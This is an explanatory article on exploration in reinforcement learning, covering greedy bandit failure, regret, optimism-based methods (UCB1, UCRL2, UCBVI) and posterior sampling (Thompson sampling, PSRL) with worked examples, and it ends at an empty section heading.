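# Exploration under uncertainty in reinforcement learning: optimism, posterior sampling and the predictability of behaviour

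## What is exploration, and when is behaviour bounded or predictable?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns from the rewards that follow its choices. The agent learns how good an action is by taking it, rather than by being given the right answer, and in the simplest problems it learns nothing about the actions it doesn't take. An agent in an unfamiliar environment therefore has to try some actions that may turn out badly, which is called exploration. Exploitation is taking the action that looks best on present evidence.

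Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) point out in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* that when an algorithm explores by experimenting on people, the current user bears the risk while the benefits go mostly to later users, so it matters how the algorithm decides what to try. Two principled families of methods for deciding this are optimism, which acts as if the best case consistent with the data were true, and posterior sampling, which draws one hypothesis at random from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true.

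### The two-armed bandit

That problem is called the bandit, after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces a few levers, or arms. Each arm pays out a random amount around a fixed average that the gambler does not know. In each round, the gambler pulls one arm and sees what it pays.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, a 2023 monograph, gives an example with two arms. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm 2 gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.75. A greedy agent pulls each arm once and then always pulls the arm with the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, its first pull of arm 2 gives 0. The agent then never returns to arm 2, because arm 1's observed average stays at 0.5 and arm 2's stays at 0. It loses an average of 0.25 per round compared with always pulling arm 2.

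One in four is a lower bound, because arm 2 may also pay 1 at first and then hit a run of zeros that brings its average below 0.5, after which the agent stops trying it. Including these cases, the chance that the agent settles on arm 1 for good is 1/3 if it breaks ties in favour of arm 2, and 1/2 if it breaks them in favour of arm 1.

The greedy rule stays stuck after bad luck because the agent sees only the reward from the arm it pulls, so a low estimate for arm 2 stops it collecting the data that would correct that estimate. If the agent could see the rewards from both arms in every round, the average for arm 2 would climb back towards 0.75 and the greedy rule would switch. Overestimates are less dangerous because the agent keeps pulling the overrated arm, which brings its average down.

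Greedy choice can succeed when the agent has enough prior knowledge. If it knows beforehand that the two averages add up to 1.25, pulling arm 1 also reveals the value of arm 2, and an agent that uses this knowledge will find the better arm. Slivkins and colleagues work out when such knowledge is enough, using what they call a decoy. This is an environment that the agent could not rule out at the outset, in which an inferior arm would be the best one and has the same average reward as it really does. If the agent doesn't know the sum, a world where arm 2 averages 0.25 is a decoy. Arm 1 averages 0.5 in that world too, so the agent can pull it forever without learning which world it is in. For a finite list of candidate environments with noisy rewards, they prove that a greedy agent which starts with one trial of each arm has some chance (possibly a very small one) of choosing an inferior arm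 forever if a decoy exists, and that it ends up choosing the best arm if none exists.

### States, actions and episodes

In a bandit the situation never changes, but in most environments an action also affects what the agent can do next. The standard model for such environments is the Markov decision process (MDP), and a bandit is an MDP with only one state. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

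For example, a cleaning robot works on a floor with a hallway and a kitchen, separated by a sticky door. The two rooms are the states. In the hallway, the robot can clean, which earns a reward of 0.2 because there is little dirt, or push the door, which earns nothing but gets it into the kitchen half of the time. Cleaning the kitchen earns 1 per step. After five steps, which make up one episode, somebody carries the robot back to the hallway and it starts again.

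A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. "Always clean" is a policy, and it earns 1 per episode if the robot starts in the hallway. The best policy is to push the door until it opens and then clean the kitchen. If the door is still closed at the last step, the robot stops pushing, because getting through then would be too late to earn anything. This policy earns 3.075 per episode on average.

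A robot that has never been in the kitchen has no evidence of this. It has recorded 0.2 for cleaning and 0 for pushing the door. It learns little from a single push, because the reward comes only if it gets through and then stays to clean. Exploration in an MDP can therefore require planning several steps ahead, whereas in a bandit one pull is enough.

### Regret

The usual measure of what learning costs is regret: the reward an agent loses, over a stated time, compared with always following the best policy. For a bandit the formula after T rounds is

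regret(T) = T × μ* − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)],

where μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(a_t) is the average reward of the arm that the agent pulled in round t.

Over ten rounds, the unlucky greedy agent pulls arm 1, then arm 2 (which pays 0), then arm 1 eight more times. Ten pulls of arm 2 would have been worth 7.5 on average. The agent's pulls were worth 9 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.75 = 5.25, so its regret is 2.25. It collected only 4.5, but regret is calculated from each arm's average payout, so a poor payout from the right arm does not count as a mistake. In a lucky run, arm 2 pays 1 at the start and its observed average never falls below 0.5, so the agent pulls arm 1 only once and its regret is 0.25.

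The same agent in the same environment can thus have very different regret from one run to the next. Belomestny and colleagues stress that regret is random, since it depends on chance in the rewards and sometimes in the algorithm itself, and they mostly study its expected value. They require at least that a learning algorithm's expected regret per round shrink towards zero as the run gets longer. Greedy choice doesn't meet this requirement. At least a third of its runs go on losing 0.25 per round forever, so its expected regret per round never drops much below 0.08.

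When a task is split into episodes, we add up the shortfall from each episode. The robot that only cleans the hallway falls short by 3.075 − 1 = 2.075 per episode, or 4.15 over two episodes (ten steps).

### Prior, posterior and confidence set

To do better, an agent needs to track how much it can trust its estimates. One way is to assign probabilities to the possible environments. The agent starts with probabilities called the prior, then uses Bayes' rule to update them on its data, which gives the posterior.

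Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, illustrate this with arms that give a reward of either 1 or 0. The prior treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the posterior mean is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). Suppose the agent has tried one arm a thousand times with 600 successes, and another five times with two successes. The first arm's posterior is concentrated around 0.60. The second arm's posterior has a mean of about 0.43, but 95 percent of its probability lies between 0.12 and 0.78. A greedy agent compares only the means, so it chooses the first arm. But the second arm has roughly an 18 percent chance of being better, so over a long run it is worth trying a few more times.

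The quality of a posterior depends on its prior. If the prior gives the true environment zero probability, the posterior will too, however much data the agent collects.

The confidence set is a cruder record than the posterior. It contains every environment that the data so far have not made implausible, without ranking them, and it shrinks as more data arrive. For the arm with two successes in five, it might contain every success rate from about 0.1 to 0.8. In an MDP, both the posterior and the confidence set range over whole environments. For the robot, each environment is one combination of how often the door opens and how much reward the kitchen gives. Optimism uses the confidence set, and posterior sampling uses the posterior.

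### What "bounded" can mean

A bound on an exploring agent's behaviour may mean a limit on its average loss, a limit on its loss in bad runs, or a fixed set of permitted actions. An agent can satisfy one of these bounds without satisfying another.

In much work on safe reinforcement learning, the designer assigns a cost to unwanted events and requires the expected total cost of a run, which is an average over possible runs, to stay below a threshold. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts this definition and states that it does not keep every run below the threshold. The paper proves a safety guarantee that holds "with high probability", but this guarantee still limits only the average cost.

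The greedy agent's expected regret is a poor guide to its regret in a single run. Over 1,000 rounds of the two-armed bandit, with ties going to arm 2, its expected regret is about 83, which is within a limit of 100 on average loss. But two runs in three lose 0.25 in total, and nearly all the others lose close to 250. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes a case in which greedy choice misses the best arm with probability at least 0.01, so the bad outcome may be much rarer. Even so, the paper notes, expected regret grows in proportion to the length of the run, and the variance of the regret is large.

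A limit on bad runs has to refer to them directly. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one version, which caps the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold. Another uses conditional value-at-risk, the average loss within the worst few percent of cases. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists it among the most common risk measures in the field. For the greedy agent, the average over the worst quarter of runs is 249.75, three times its overall average. The strictest version requires the total cost to stay under the threshold with probability 1, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats as a separate problem.

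*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, with a suitable cost function, a limit on the average cost can imply a limit on probability, though the two are not equivalent. Suppose the cost is the number of departures from a safe region. If the expected number is at most 0.05, the probability of any departure is also at most 0.05. The reverse does not hold, because a run with a one percent chance of a thousand departures has an expected count of ten.

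Limits on permitted actions work differently, because they apply at every step and do not bound loss. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot forbids it to touch the door. The robot never breaks the rule, so an observer can be certain that it will stay in the hallway. It also loses 2.075 in every episode for as long as it runs. The rule may well be worth this loss if the kitchen contains something fragile.

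### What "predictable" can mean

Behaviour can be predictable in two senses. It is repeatable if it is nearly the same across independent runs of the same agent in the same environment. It is foreseeable if someone who knows the algorithm and its data can work out the next action in advance.

A greedy agent with a fixed rule for ties is perfectly foreseeable. Anyone with its record of payouts can compare the averages and name the next arm. It is not repeatable, because the payouts of the first few rounds can send one run to arm 1 and another to arm 2 for good. Russo and colleagues simulated a greedy agent ten thousand times on three arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for a thousand rounds each. Some runs settled on the best arm and others stuck with a worse one. (The order for breaking ties also varied between their simulations, which adds to the spread.)

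If the agent chooses by flipping a fair coin instead of following the greedy rule, nobody can foresee its next pull. Over 1,000 rounds, however, it will pull each arm between 450 and 550 times in almost every run, so its overall split between the arms is highly repeatable. It also performs poorly, with an expected regret of 125. Neither form of predictability is evidence that an agent does its task well.

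In *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, Osband and Van Roy (2017) define a learning algorithm as one that, before each episode, maps the history of everything observed so far to a probability distribution over policies. The agent then draws its policy from that distribution. An observer with the same history can always calculate the distribution, but can predict the policy with certainty only if the distribution puts all its weight on one. Even an algorithm whose policy is always predictable from the history can behave differently from run to run, because the histories differ.

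### Overseers

An overseer is anyone who can reward, correct, interrupt or shut down the agent, such as the robot's owner or a colleague who can reach the off switch. For the agent, an overseer's actions are part of the environment. If the owner switches the robot off whenever it bangs on the door, then pushing the door has some probability of leading to a state in which the robot earns nothing for the rest of the episode. At the start, the robot does not know that probability or how often the door opens.

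The robot also cannot learn how its owner reacts to a push without pushing, unless someone tells it or it sees the owner react to something similar. The prior, the posterior and the confidence set should therefore include uncertainty about overseers too. People may be harder to model than doors. An owner who tolerates the first push may switch the robot off at the fifth, and a model whose states record only which room the robot is in cannot represent that change.

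## How does an optimistic agent decide what to try?

An optimistic agent assumes that each option has the highest value that is plausible given its data, then takes the option with the highest assumed value. In a bandit problem, the agent computes one score per arm. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) introduced the standard rule, UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. They derived it from a 1995 rule by Agrawal.

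### A bonus for arms with few tries

Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, sets out the rule in two steps. The agent first pulls each arm once. From then on it always pulls the arm with the highest score, where

score = average reward from the arm so far + √(2 ln t / n).

Here t is the number of pulls so far across all arms, n is the number of pulls of this arm, and ln is the natural logarithm. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1.

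Suppose the agent has pulled arm 1 ninety times with an average of 0.60, and arm 2 ten times with an average of 0.50. With t = 100, 2 ln t is about 9.21. Arm 1 scores 0.60 + √(9.21/90), or about 0.92, and arm 2 scores 0.50 + √(9.21/10), or about 1.46. The agent pulls arm 2, even though arm 1 has the higher average. The choice involves no randomness, so it is predictable.

A score of 1.46 is a generous upper limit on the arm's true average. It isn't a forecast, since no pull can give a reward above 1. Auer and colleagues chose the bonus so that an arm's true average exceeds its score with probability at most 1/t⁴, which is one in a hundred million when t is 100.

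They compared such rules with a simpler one that usually pulls the arm with the best average and occasionally picks an arm at random. Random picks fall equally often on every arm, including those that have already done badly many times. In their experiments, this hurt the simpler rule when there were several inferior arms with very different averages. UCB1 goes back to a poor arm only when the arm's bonus is large enough to make up for its low average.

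### Why a wrong guess corrects itself

An arm can have a high score because its average reward is high or because the agent has rarely pulled it. Pulling it is the right choice if its average reward is high, and otherwise the pull shrinks the bonus and lowers the score. Osband and Van Roy make the same point about optimism in general. They say that when the chosen action is not close to the best, its estimate must have been too high, and the agent learns from trying it.

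In the example, if arm 2 keeps averaging exactly 0.50, the agent pulls it 44 more times in a row before arm 1 scores higher again. In the earlier bandit, where one unlucky pull made the greedy agent abandon arm 2 for good, UCB1 returns to arm 2 on the fifth pull. By then, arm 1's bonus has shrunk, and arm 2's has grown because t has increased while its n has stayed at one.

Auer and colleagues use this to limit the number of mistakes. The agent pulls an inferior arm only if the best arm's average is unusually low, the inferior arm's average is unusually high, or the inferior arm's bonus is still more than half the gap between the two true averages. The bonus drops below half the gap once the agent has pulled the inferior arm 8 ln T / gap² times, where T is the length of the run. With a gap of 0.25 and a million rounds, that is about 1,768 pulls, and unusual averages add fewer than five to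 the expected total. On average, the agent therefore pulls the inferior arm in less than 0.2 percent of rounds. It never stops trying that arm completely, because ln t keeps growing and eventually makes any neglected arm's average plus bonus the highest.

For a gap of 0.01, the same formula gives more than a million pulls, so it gives no guarantee for a run of that length. But each of those mistakes reduces expected reward by only 0.01.

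The size of the bonus is a design choice. Auer and colleagues also tried a smaller one that depends on how much each arm's rewards vary. In the worked example, if the rewards are all 0 or 1, this bonus is about a third of the original. The agent still chooses arm 2, but goes back to arm 1 after 16 pulls instead of 44. This version did substantially better than UCB1 in essentially all their experiments, though they could not prove a regret bound for it.

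### UCRL2: choosing a policy and a world together

In an MDP, the agent can be optimistic about where its actions lead as well as about their rewards. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) developed the standard method, UCRL2, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent knows which states and actions exist but not the rewards or the transition probabilities. It tries to maximise its long-run average reward per step, following one policy for a while and then computing a new one. Jaksch and colleagues call the period spent on each policy an episode. Unlike the cleaning robot's five-step episodes, these have no fixed length and end without a reset.

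At the start of an episode, the agent goes through every pair of a state and an action. It works out the average reward it has received there and how often each next state has followed. It then puts a margin of error around both:

reward margin = √(3.5 ln(2SAt/δ) / N)

transition margin = √(14 S ln(2At/δ) / N)

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, t is the current step, and N is the number of times the agent has tried the state-action pair (or 1 if it never has). The designer chooses δ, a small probability of failure. The transition margin limits the sum of the absolute differences between the observed transition frequencies and the probabilities in a candidate MDP. The confidence set contains every MDP that stays within all these margins, and the probability that it excludes the true MDP at step t is below δ/(15t⁶).

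These margins are wide. With 20 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, an agent that visits all 80 state-action pairs equally often has tried each pair 1,250 times after 100,000 steps. The transition margin is then 1.93. Two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 on this measure, so the agent has ruled out almost nothing about where its actions lead. After a million steps, the transition margin is 0.65 and the reward margin is 0.08.

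The agent next looks for the policy and the MDP in the confidence set that together give the highest average reward. The set contains infinitely many MDPs, so the agent cannot check them one at a time. Jaksch and colleagues treat the choice of MDP as part of the action. In each state, the agent picks what to do and, within the margins, what will happen as a result. This turns the search into an ordinary planning problem, which they solve with extended value iteration.

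The procedure starts by giving every state a value of zero. In each round, it scores each action available in a state by adding the highest plausible reward to the highest plausible average value of the next state. The highest score becomes the state's new value. After i rounds, a state's value is the most reward the agent could expect to collect in i steps from there, under the most favourable plausible rewards and transition probabilities.

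To find the most favourable transition probabilities, the procedure adds half the margin to the probability of the best next state and takes the same amount away from the others, starting with the worst. Suppose the cleaning robot's floor also has a cupboard with nothing to clean, and the current values are 4 for the kitchen, 1 for the hallway and 0 for the cupboard. Pushing the door has led to the kitchen 50 percent of the time, to the hallway 30 percent and to the cupboard 20 percent. With a margin of 0.6, the procedure raises the kitchen's probability to 80 percent and cuts the cupboard's to zero and the hallway's to 20 percent. The average value of the next state rises from 2.3 to 3.4.

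The rounds stop when every state's value grows by nearly the same amount. That amount is the average reward per step in the optimistic world, and the new policy takes the best action found for each state. A robot that has never entered the kitchen can't rule out that the kitchen gives the maximum reward, so the kitchen gets a high value and the policy has the robot push the door to reach it. In this way, the agent can plan several steps ahead to reach a state it has never visited.

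### How often the policy changes

The agent then follows its policy until it has tried some state-action pair as many times during the episode as in all earlier episodes combined. If the robot had pushed the door eight times before the episode began, it can push eight more times before it has to compute a new policy. If it had never tried a pair before the episode, it has to compute a new policy after trying that pair once.

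One reason to wait before changing policy is that each new policy may send the agent to a different part of the environment, and getting there takes time. The proof by Jaksch and colleagues allows for a possible loss of reward in every episode, so having fewer episodes reduces the total loss it has to allow for.

The doubling rule puts a limit on the number of episodes. A pair's count can double only about 20 times before it reaches a million. Jaksch and colleagues prove that the number of episodes in T steps is at most

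S × A × log₂(8T / (S × A)),

provided that T is at least S × A. For 20 states, 4 actions and a million steps, this is 80 × log₂(100,000), or about 1,330. The agent keeps each policy for at least 750 steps on average. Another million steps would add only 80 to the limit.

The policy can change often at the start, when counts are small and double quickly. The limit on the number of changes is already about 800 for the first 10,000 steps. There is no such limit on the size of each change, so a new policy may be the same as the old one or may prescribe a different action in every state. UCRL2 is predictable as long as it has a fixed rule for breaking ties, but an observer who has watched only the last episode may be quite wrong about the next one.

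### When optimism can't be disproved

An optimistic agent can correct a wrong guess only if it can test it. Suppose the robot's list of rooms includes a bricked-up pantry. The robot never gets in, so it never sees evidence that the pantry gives less than the maximum reward. It also can't establish that the chance of getting in is exactly zero, because any number of failures is consistent with a very small probability of success.

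Jaksch and colleagues acknowledge that UCRL2 fails in such environments. It keeps assuming that the unreachable state is excellent and that there is a slight chance of reaching it from every other state, and it doesn't find the best policy for the states it can reach. They suggest having the agent assume that transitions it has never observed are impossible, and spend some time between episodes trying the state-action pairs it has visited least. The agent could then lose a lot of reward early on, before it has discovered which transitions exist.

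### UCBVI: adding the bonus to values

Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) return to something closer to UCB1 in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, upper confidence bound value iteration (UCBVI), is for tasks with episodes of a fixed, known length. It does not search through plausible worlds. It estimates a single MDP from the observed frequencies, and before each episode it works backwards from the last step, calculating

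value of an action = its reward + the average estimated value of the next state + a bonus.

The agent caps each action's value at H, the number of steps in an episode, because the total reward cannot exceed H when each reward is at most 1. It gives the value H to any action it has never tried. During the episode, the agent takes the action with the highest value in each state.

Because the calculation runs backwards from later steps to earlier ones, the value of an action includes the bonuses of the actions that could follow it. If the robot knows little about the kitchen, the actions there have large bonuses. These raise the value of being in the kitchen, and therefore the value of pushing the door in the hallway.

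The simpler of the two bonuses that Azar and colleagues propose is 7HL/√N, where N is again the number of tries and L = ln(5SAT/δ). For the original robot, with two rooms, two actions and five-step episodes, L is about 19.8 over a million steps if δ is 0.05. The bonus then stays above 5 until the robot has tried an action in a given room more than 19,000 times. Until then, the value stays at the cap regardless of the robot's data on the action. Azar and colleagues chose the constants for a proof, and a practical system would probably need much smaller ones.

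The bonus has an advantage over UCRL2's margins in large environments. An action's possible outcomes take S probabilities to describe, but its value is only one number. UCRL2's transition margin therefore grows with the square root of S, whereas the simple UCBVI bonus depends on S only through a logarithm. UCBVI's second bonus depends mainly on how much the estimated values of the possible next states differ. If an action leads to one of ten rooms that are about equally good, the agent has less need to learn the exact probabilities.

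Neu and Pike-Burke (2020) prove in *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that, for a broad class of confidence sets, any method that chooses an optimistic world can be rewritten as one that adds a bonus. The bonus is the amount by which the most favourable plausible probabilities raise the average value of the next state. In the cupboard example, this is 3.4 − 2.3 = 1.1. An agent that adds 1.1 to the value of pushing the door gives that action the same value as an agent that imagines an easier door. The agent's behaviour depends on the size and shape of the confidence set, not on which of the two equivalent methods it uses.

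### How separate optimism becomes excessive

UCRL2 gives each state-action pair its own margin of error and assumes the most favourable values within all of them at once. Osband and Van Roy use a small example to show why this is too optimistic. An agent with only one available action starts each episode in the same state and moves to one of 2N other states, all equally likely. Half of those states give a reward of 1 and the other half give 0, so the average reward per episode is 0.5. Since the agent has no choices to make, the example tests only how accurately it can estimate that average.

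Say there are 100 next states and the agent has completed 10,000 episodes. If it simply averages its rewards, a rough margin of one over the square root of the number of observations gives 0.01, so the optimistic estimate is 0.51. Now suppose that it estimates each state's reward separately. It has visited each one about 100 times, which gives a margin of 0.1. Adding 0.1 to all 100 rewards raises the value of an episode to 0.60. The excess is ten times larger, and ten is the square root of the number of states. (If the agent knows that no reward can exceed 1, it can raise only the states that pay 0, and the estimate is 0.55.)

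Each of the 100 optimistic guesses is reasonable by itself. But errors in separate estimates tend to cancel out, so all 100 are extremely unlikely to be at their limits in the same direction. Osband and Van Roy describe this geometrically. The separate margins form a box, and the environments that are plausible overall form an ellipse inside it. An optimistic agent acts as if the true environment were at the corner of the box, far outside the ellipse.

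They simulated 1,000 episodes of this example with a version of UCRL2 adapted to fixed-length episodes. Its estimates became far too high as the number of states grew, even when they gave it the exact transition probabilities and left only the rewards unknown. Overestimates also build up over a long episode when an agent is optimistic about each step separately. Azar and colleagues added UCBVI's second bonus to address this problem, and they show that the relevant errors then grow with the square root of the episode's length instead of in proportion to it.

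An overly optimistic agent corrects itself slowly, and until then it keeps returning to places that its data already give it good reason to avoid. Bourel, Maillard and Talebi (2020) report in *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* that UCRL2 and its variants go through long initial periods without useful learning, even in simple environments. They attribute this to loose margins and to extended value iteration, which considers moves to any state, including states that have never followed the action in question.

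Researchers disagree about whether optimism can avoid this with a reasonable amount of computing. Osband and Van Roy suspect that it can't in general, because finding the best case within an ellipse can be much harder than finding it within a box. In some bandit problems with many related arms, finding the best case within an ellipse is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for large cases. They left the question open for ordinary MDPs. UCBVI, which Osband helped develop in the same year, is evidence that optimism can do better than it does with a box. It needs about as much computing per episode as planning in a known MDP, and its regret guarantee is much better than UCRL2's in long runs.

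Bourel and colleagues kept UCRL2's basic design but tightened its margins and limited the agent's optimism to next states that the data support. In their experiments, this shortened the unproductive initial period by a factor of about ten. Much of UCRL2's wasted exploration therefore seems to come from how it measures uncertainty rather than from optimism itself.

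## How does a posterior-sampling agent decide what to try?

A posterior-sampling agent draws one possible environment at random from its posterior, works out the best thing to do there, and does it. It draws probable environments more often, so it mostly does what looks best on present evidence but sometimes tries something else. In bandit problems, this method is called Thompson sampling, after W. R. Thompson, who proposed it in 1933 for choosing between treatments in medical trials.

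### One draw per arm

When rewards are 0 or 1, the agent can represent its uncertainty about an arm's success rate θ with a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) gives each θ a probability density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1). The agent starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats all success rates as equally likely. It adds 1 to a after each success and 1 to b after each failure. The distribution has mean a/(a + b) and gets narrower as a + b grows.

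In the UCB1 example, arm 1 averaged 0.60 over ninety pulls and arm 2 averaged 0.50 over ten. With rewards of 0 or 1, that means 54 successes and 36 failures for arm 1, and five of each for arm 2. The posterior for arm 1 is Beta(55, 37), with mean 0.60 and standard deviation 0.05. The posterior for arm 2 is Beta(6, 6), with mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.14.

The agent draws one number from each arm's posterior and pulls the arm with the higher number. If it draws 0.57 for arm 1 and 0.63 for arm 2, it pulls arm 2. A success then changes arm 2's posterior to Beta(7, 6), and a failure changes it to Beta(6, 7). The agent draws two new numbers for the next pull.

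Arm 2 gets the higher number about 25 percent of the time. This is the posterior probability that arm 2 is the better arm, which is why some researchers call the method probability matching. UCB1 would pull arm 2 another 44 times in a row, whereas a Thompson sampling agent mixes the two arms from the start. If arm 2's average stayed the same over 44 more pulls, the Thompson sampling agent would then choose it about 12 percent of the time.

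Russo and colleagues warn against a common misreading of the method. The agent draws a plausible success rate for each arm, not a plausible reward. Suppose the true success rates are 0.60 for arm 1 and 0.50 for arm 2. If the agent drew a reward of 0 or 1 for each arm and broke ties with a coin, it would keep choosing arm 2 about 45 percent of the time, because rewards stay random however much the agent learns. When the agent draws success rates, it explores less as data reduces its uncertainty about them.

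Thompson sampling also rarely tries arms that past results have already shown to be bad. Russo and colleagues extend their earlier example of a well-tried arm and a little-tried one by adding a third arm with 400 successes in a thousand tries. The agent chooses the little-tried arm about 18 percent of the time and almost never chooses the third.

### PSRL: one world per episode

*A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) applied the same idea to MDPs. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) gave the method its current name, posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL), and proved the first regret bound for it.

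The agent's posterior now covers whole environments. For each state and action, it has one distribution over the average reward and another over the probabilities of the next states. The second is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Before each episode, the agent draws one complete MDP from the posterior and computes the best policy for it. It follows that policy until the episode ends, then updates the posterior on what it saw.

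The cleaning robot knows that cleaning the hallway earns 0.2 per step. It has pushed the sticky door three times without success and has never seen the kitchen. If it started from uniform priors, its posterior for the door is Beta(1, 4). It might draw a world where the door opens 30 percent of the time and cleaning the kitchen earns 0.9 per step. In that world, pushing until the last step is worth about 2.05 per episode and cleaning the hallway is worth 1, so the robot pushes. Before the next episode, it might draw a world where the door opens 5 percent of the time and cleaning the kitchen earns 0.5. Pushing is worth less than cleaning the hallway in that world, so the robot cleans the hallway for all five steps and learns nothing about the door.

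Planning is simpler than for UCRL2, because the agent only has to solve one MDP at a time.

Neither PSRL nor optimism is the ideal way to explore. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) points out that Thompson sampling and the UCB family don't come from dynamic programming, the standard technique for finding the best sequence of decisions. An ideal agent would weigh the immediate loss from each action against the future value of the information it might bring. But according to *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), the computation this requires grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

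Because of this shortcut, PSRL never takes an action just to gain information. A note beside the kitchen door might say how often the door opens, but reading it would take one step and earn nothing. Any world the robot draws already includes a figure for the door, so the best policy for that world never includes reading the note. An optimistic agent ignores the note for the same reason. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that other methods can explore much more efficiently than either approach in some problems where actions reveal information in complicated ways.

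### Why the agent keeps its sample for a whole episode

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with ten steps to each end. A prize is at one end, and the agent thinks each end is equally likely. Each episode lasts ten steps. A PSRL agent draws a world, say one with the prize on the left, and walks left for ten steps. By the end of the episode it knows where the prize is, even if it walked to the wrong end.

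An agent that drew a new world at every step would often change direction. To reach an end, its next nine draws would all have to send it the same way as the first, and the chance of that is 1/2⁹, or one in 512. With twenty steps to each end and twenty-step episodes, the chance is about one in 524,000. The agent sees nothing informative before it reaches an end, so a failed episode leaves its posterior unchanged and it is no more likely to succeed in the next one.

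Strens made this argument in 2000 against earlier work that resampled as often as possible. He wrote that an agent that keeps one hypothesis for a while explores consistently and can test the hypothesis properly. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues use the term "deep exploration" for exploration that accounts for what an action will let the agent learn later. They say that resampling at every step does not achieve it.

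The agent also keeps a bad sample for the whole episode. If the door has jammed but the robot has sampled a model in which it opens easily, the robot keeps pushing until the episode ends. In tasks without resets, the designer has to decide when the agent should draw a new sample. Strens suggests a fixed interval based on how far ahead the agent needs to plan, and Osband and colleagues use UCRL2's doubling rule.

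Strens tested his method on three small problems, including a chain of five states in which the agent earned 10 per step at the far end, or 2 for going back to the start. On 20 percent of steps, the agent's action had the opposite effect. Over the first 1,000 steps, his method earned 3,158 on average, compared with 2,855 for an agent that estimated the same kind of model but chose its exploratory actions by a rule of thumb. The best possible policy would have earned 3,677.

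In a maze with 264 states, posterior sampling earned 750 over the first 20,000 steps, while the rule of thumb earned 1,508. By the eighth block of 20,000 steps, the two were almost level, at 1,864 and 1,856. Strens's results therefore support posterior sampling as a way of finding a good policy, but they don't show that it always earns more early on.

### Optimism on average

A sampled world can be better or worse than the real one. Osband and Van Roy nevertheless describe PSRL as "stochastically optimistic". By their definition, a random quantity X is stochastically optimistic for Y if

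E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every increasing convex function u,

where E is the average and a convex function is one that curves upwards or is straight. X must have at least as high a mean as Y, and if the means are equal, X must be at least as spread out.

For PSRL, X is the reward the agent expects from its policy in the sampled world, and Y is the reward the best policy would earn in the true world. If the agent's prior is right, the sampled world and the true world have the same probability distribution given the data. X and Y therefore do too, so the condition holds with equality.

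A two-armed bandit shows how this helps the agent learn. The agent knows that arm 1 averages 0.6 and that arm 2 averages either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal probability. Someone who knew arm 2's true average could earn 0.9 half the time and 0.6 otherwise, or 0.75 on average. The sampled value of the agent's chosen arm also averages 0.75, because the agent draws 0.9 for arm 2 half the time and otherwise chooses arm 1. But the agent earns only 0.6 on average, because arm 1 pays 0.6 and arm 2's two possible averages have a mean of 0.6. The shortfall of 0.15 is both the agent's expected regret on this pull and the amount by which its samples overstate what it will earn.

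Osband, Van Roy and Russo prove that, when the prior is right, the reward an agent loses by not acting optimally equals, on average, the amount by which its reward falls short of what its samples led it to expect. An agent that is losing reward therefore also gets data that can correct its samples. This resembles the self-correction in UCB1, but it works only on average. For example, if arm 2 really averages 0.9 and the agent draws 0.3 for it, the agent pulls arm 1 and learns nothing about arm 2.

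### How sampling avoids adding up best cases

In the earlier example with 100 possible next states, UCRL2's separate margins led to an estimate far above what the data justified. A PSRL agent also draws a separate reward for each of the 100 states, but some draws are too high and others too low, so the errors mostly cancel. If each draw has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of all 100 has a standard deviation of 0.01.

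Osband and Van Roy (2017) show in *On Optimistic versus Randomized Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* how the same problem arises over time. An agent can take one route for a sure reward of 1 or another whose total reward is uncertain. Say its best guess for the uncertain total is 0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If that uncertainty is spread evenly over four independent steps, each step has a standard deviation of 0.125. An optimistic agent that adds one standard deviation per step values the route at 0.5 and turns it down. If the same uncertainty is spread over 100 steps, each has a standard deviation of 0.025, so the agent values the route at 2.5 and takes it, although its uncertainty about the total hasn't changed.

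A posterior-sampling agent chooses the uncertain route as often as its posterior makes that route the better one, which is about one time in 30,000 in both cases.

A smaller bonus reduces the problem but may not remove it. Russo and colleagues simulated a website that picks 100 of 1,000 items to show each user, who clicks on the first appealing one. Their optimistic method assumed that every item on the list was as appealing as the data allowed. Thompson sampling had far lower regret over 20,000 rounds, averaged across 1,000 simulated problems. Cutting the bonus to 5 percent of its original size, about the best setting for this task, improved the optimistic method, but it still did worse than Thompson sampling. They suspect that the box shape of the confidence set causes the remaining gap, since changing the bonus changes the size of the box but not its shape.

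### PSRL and UCRL2 in simulation

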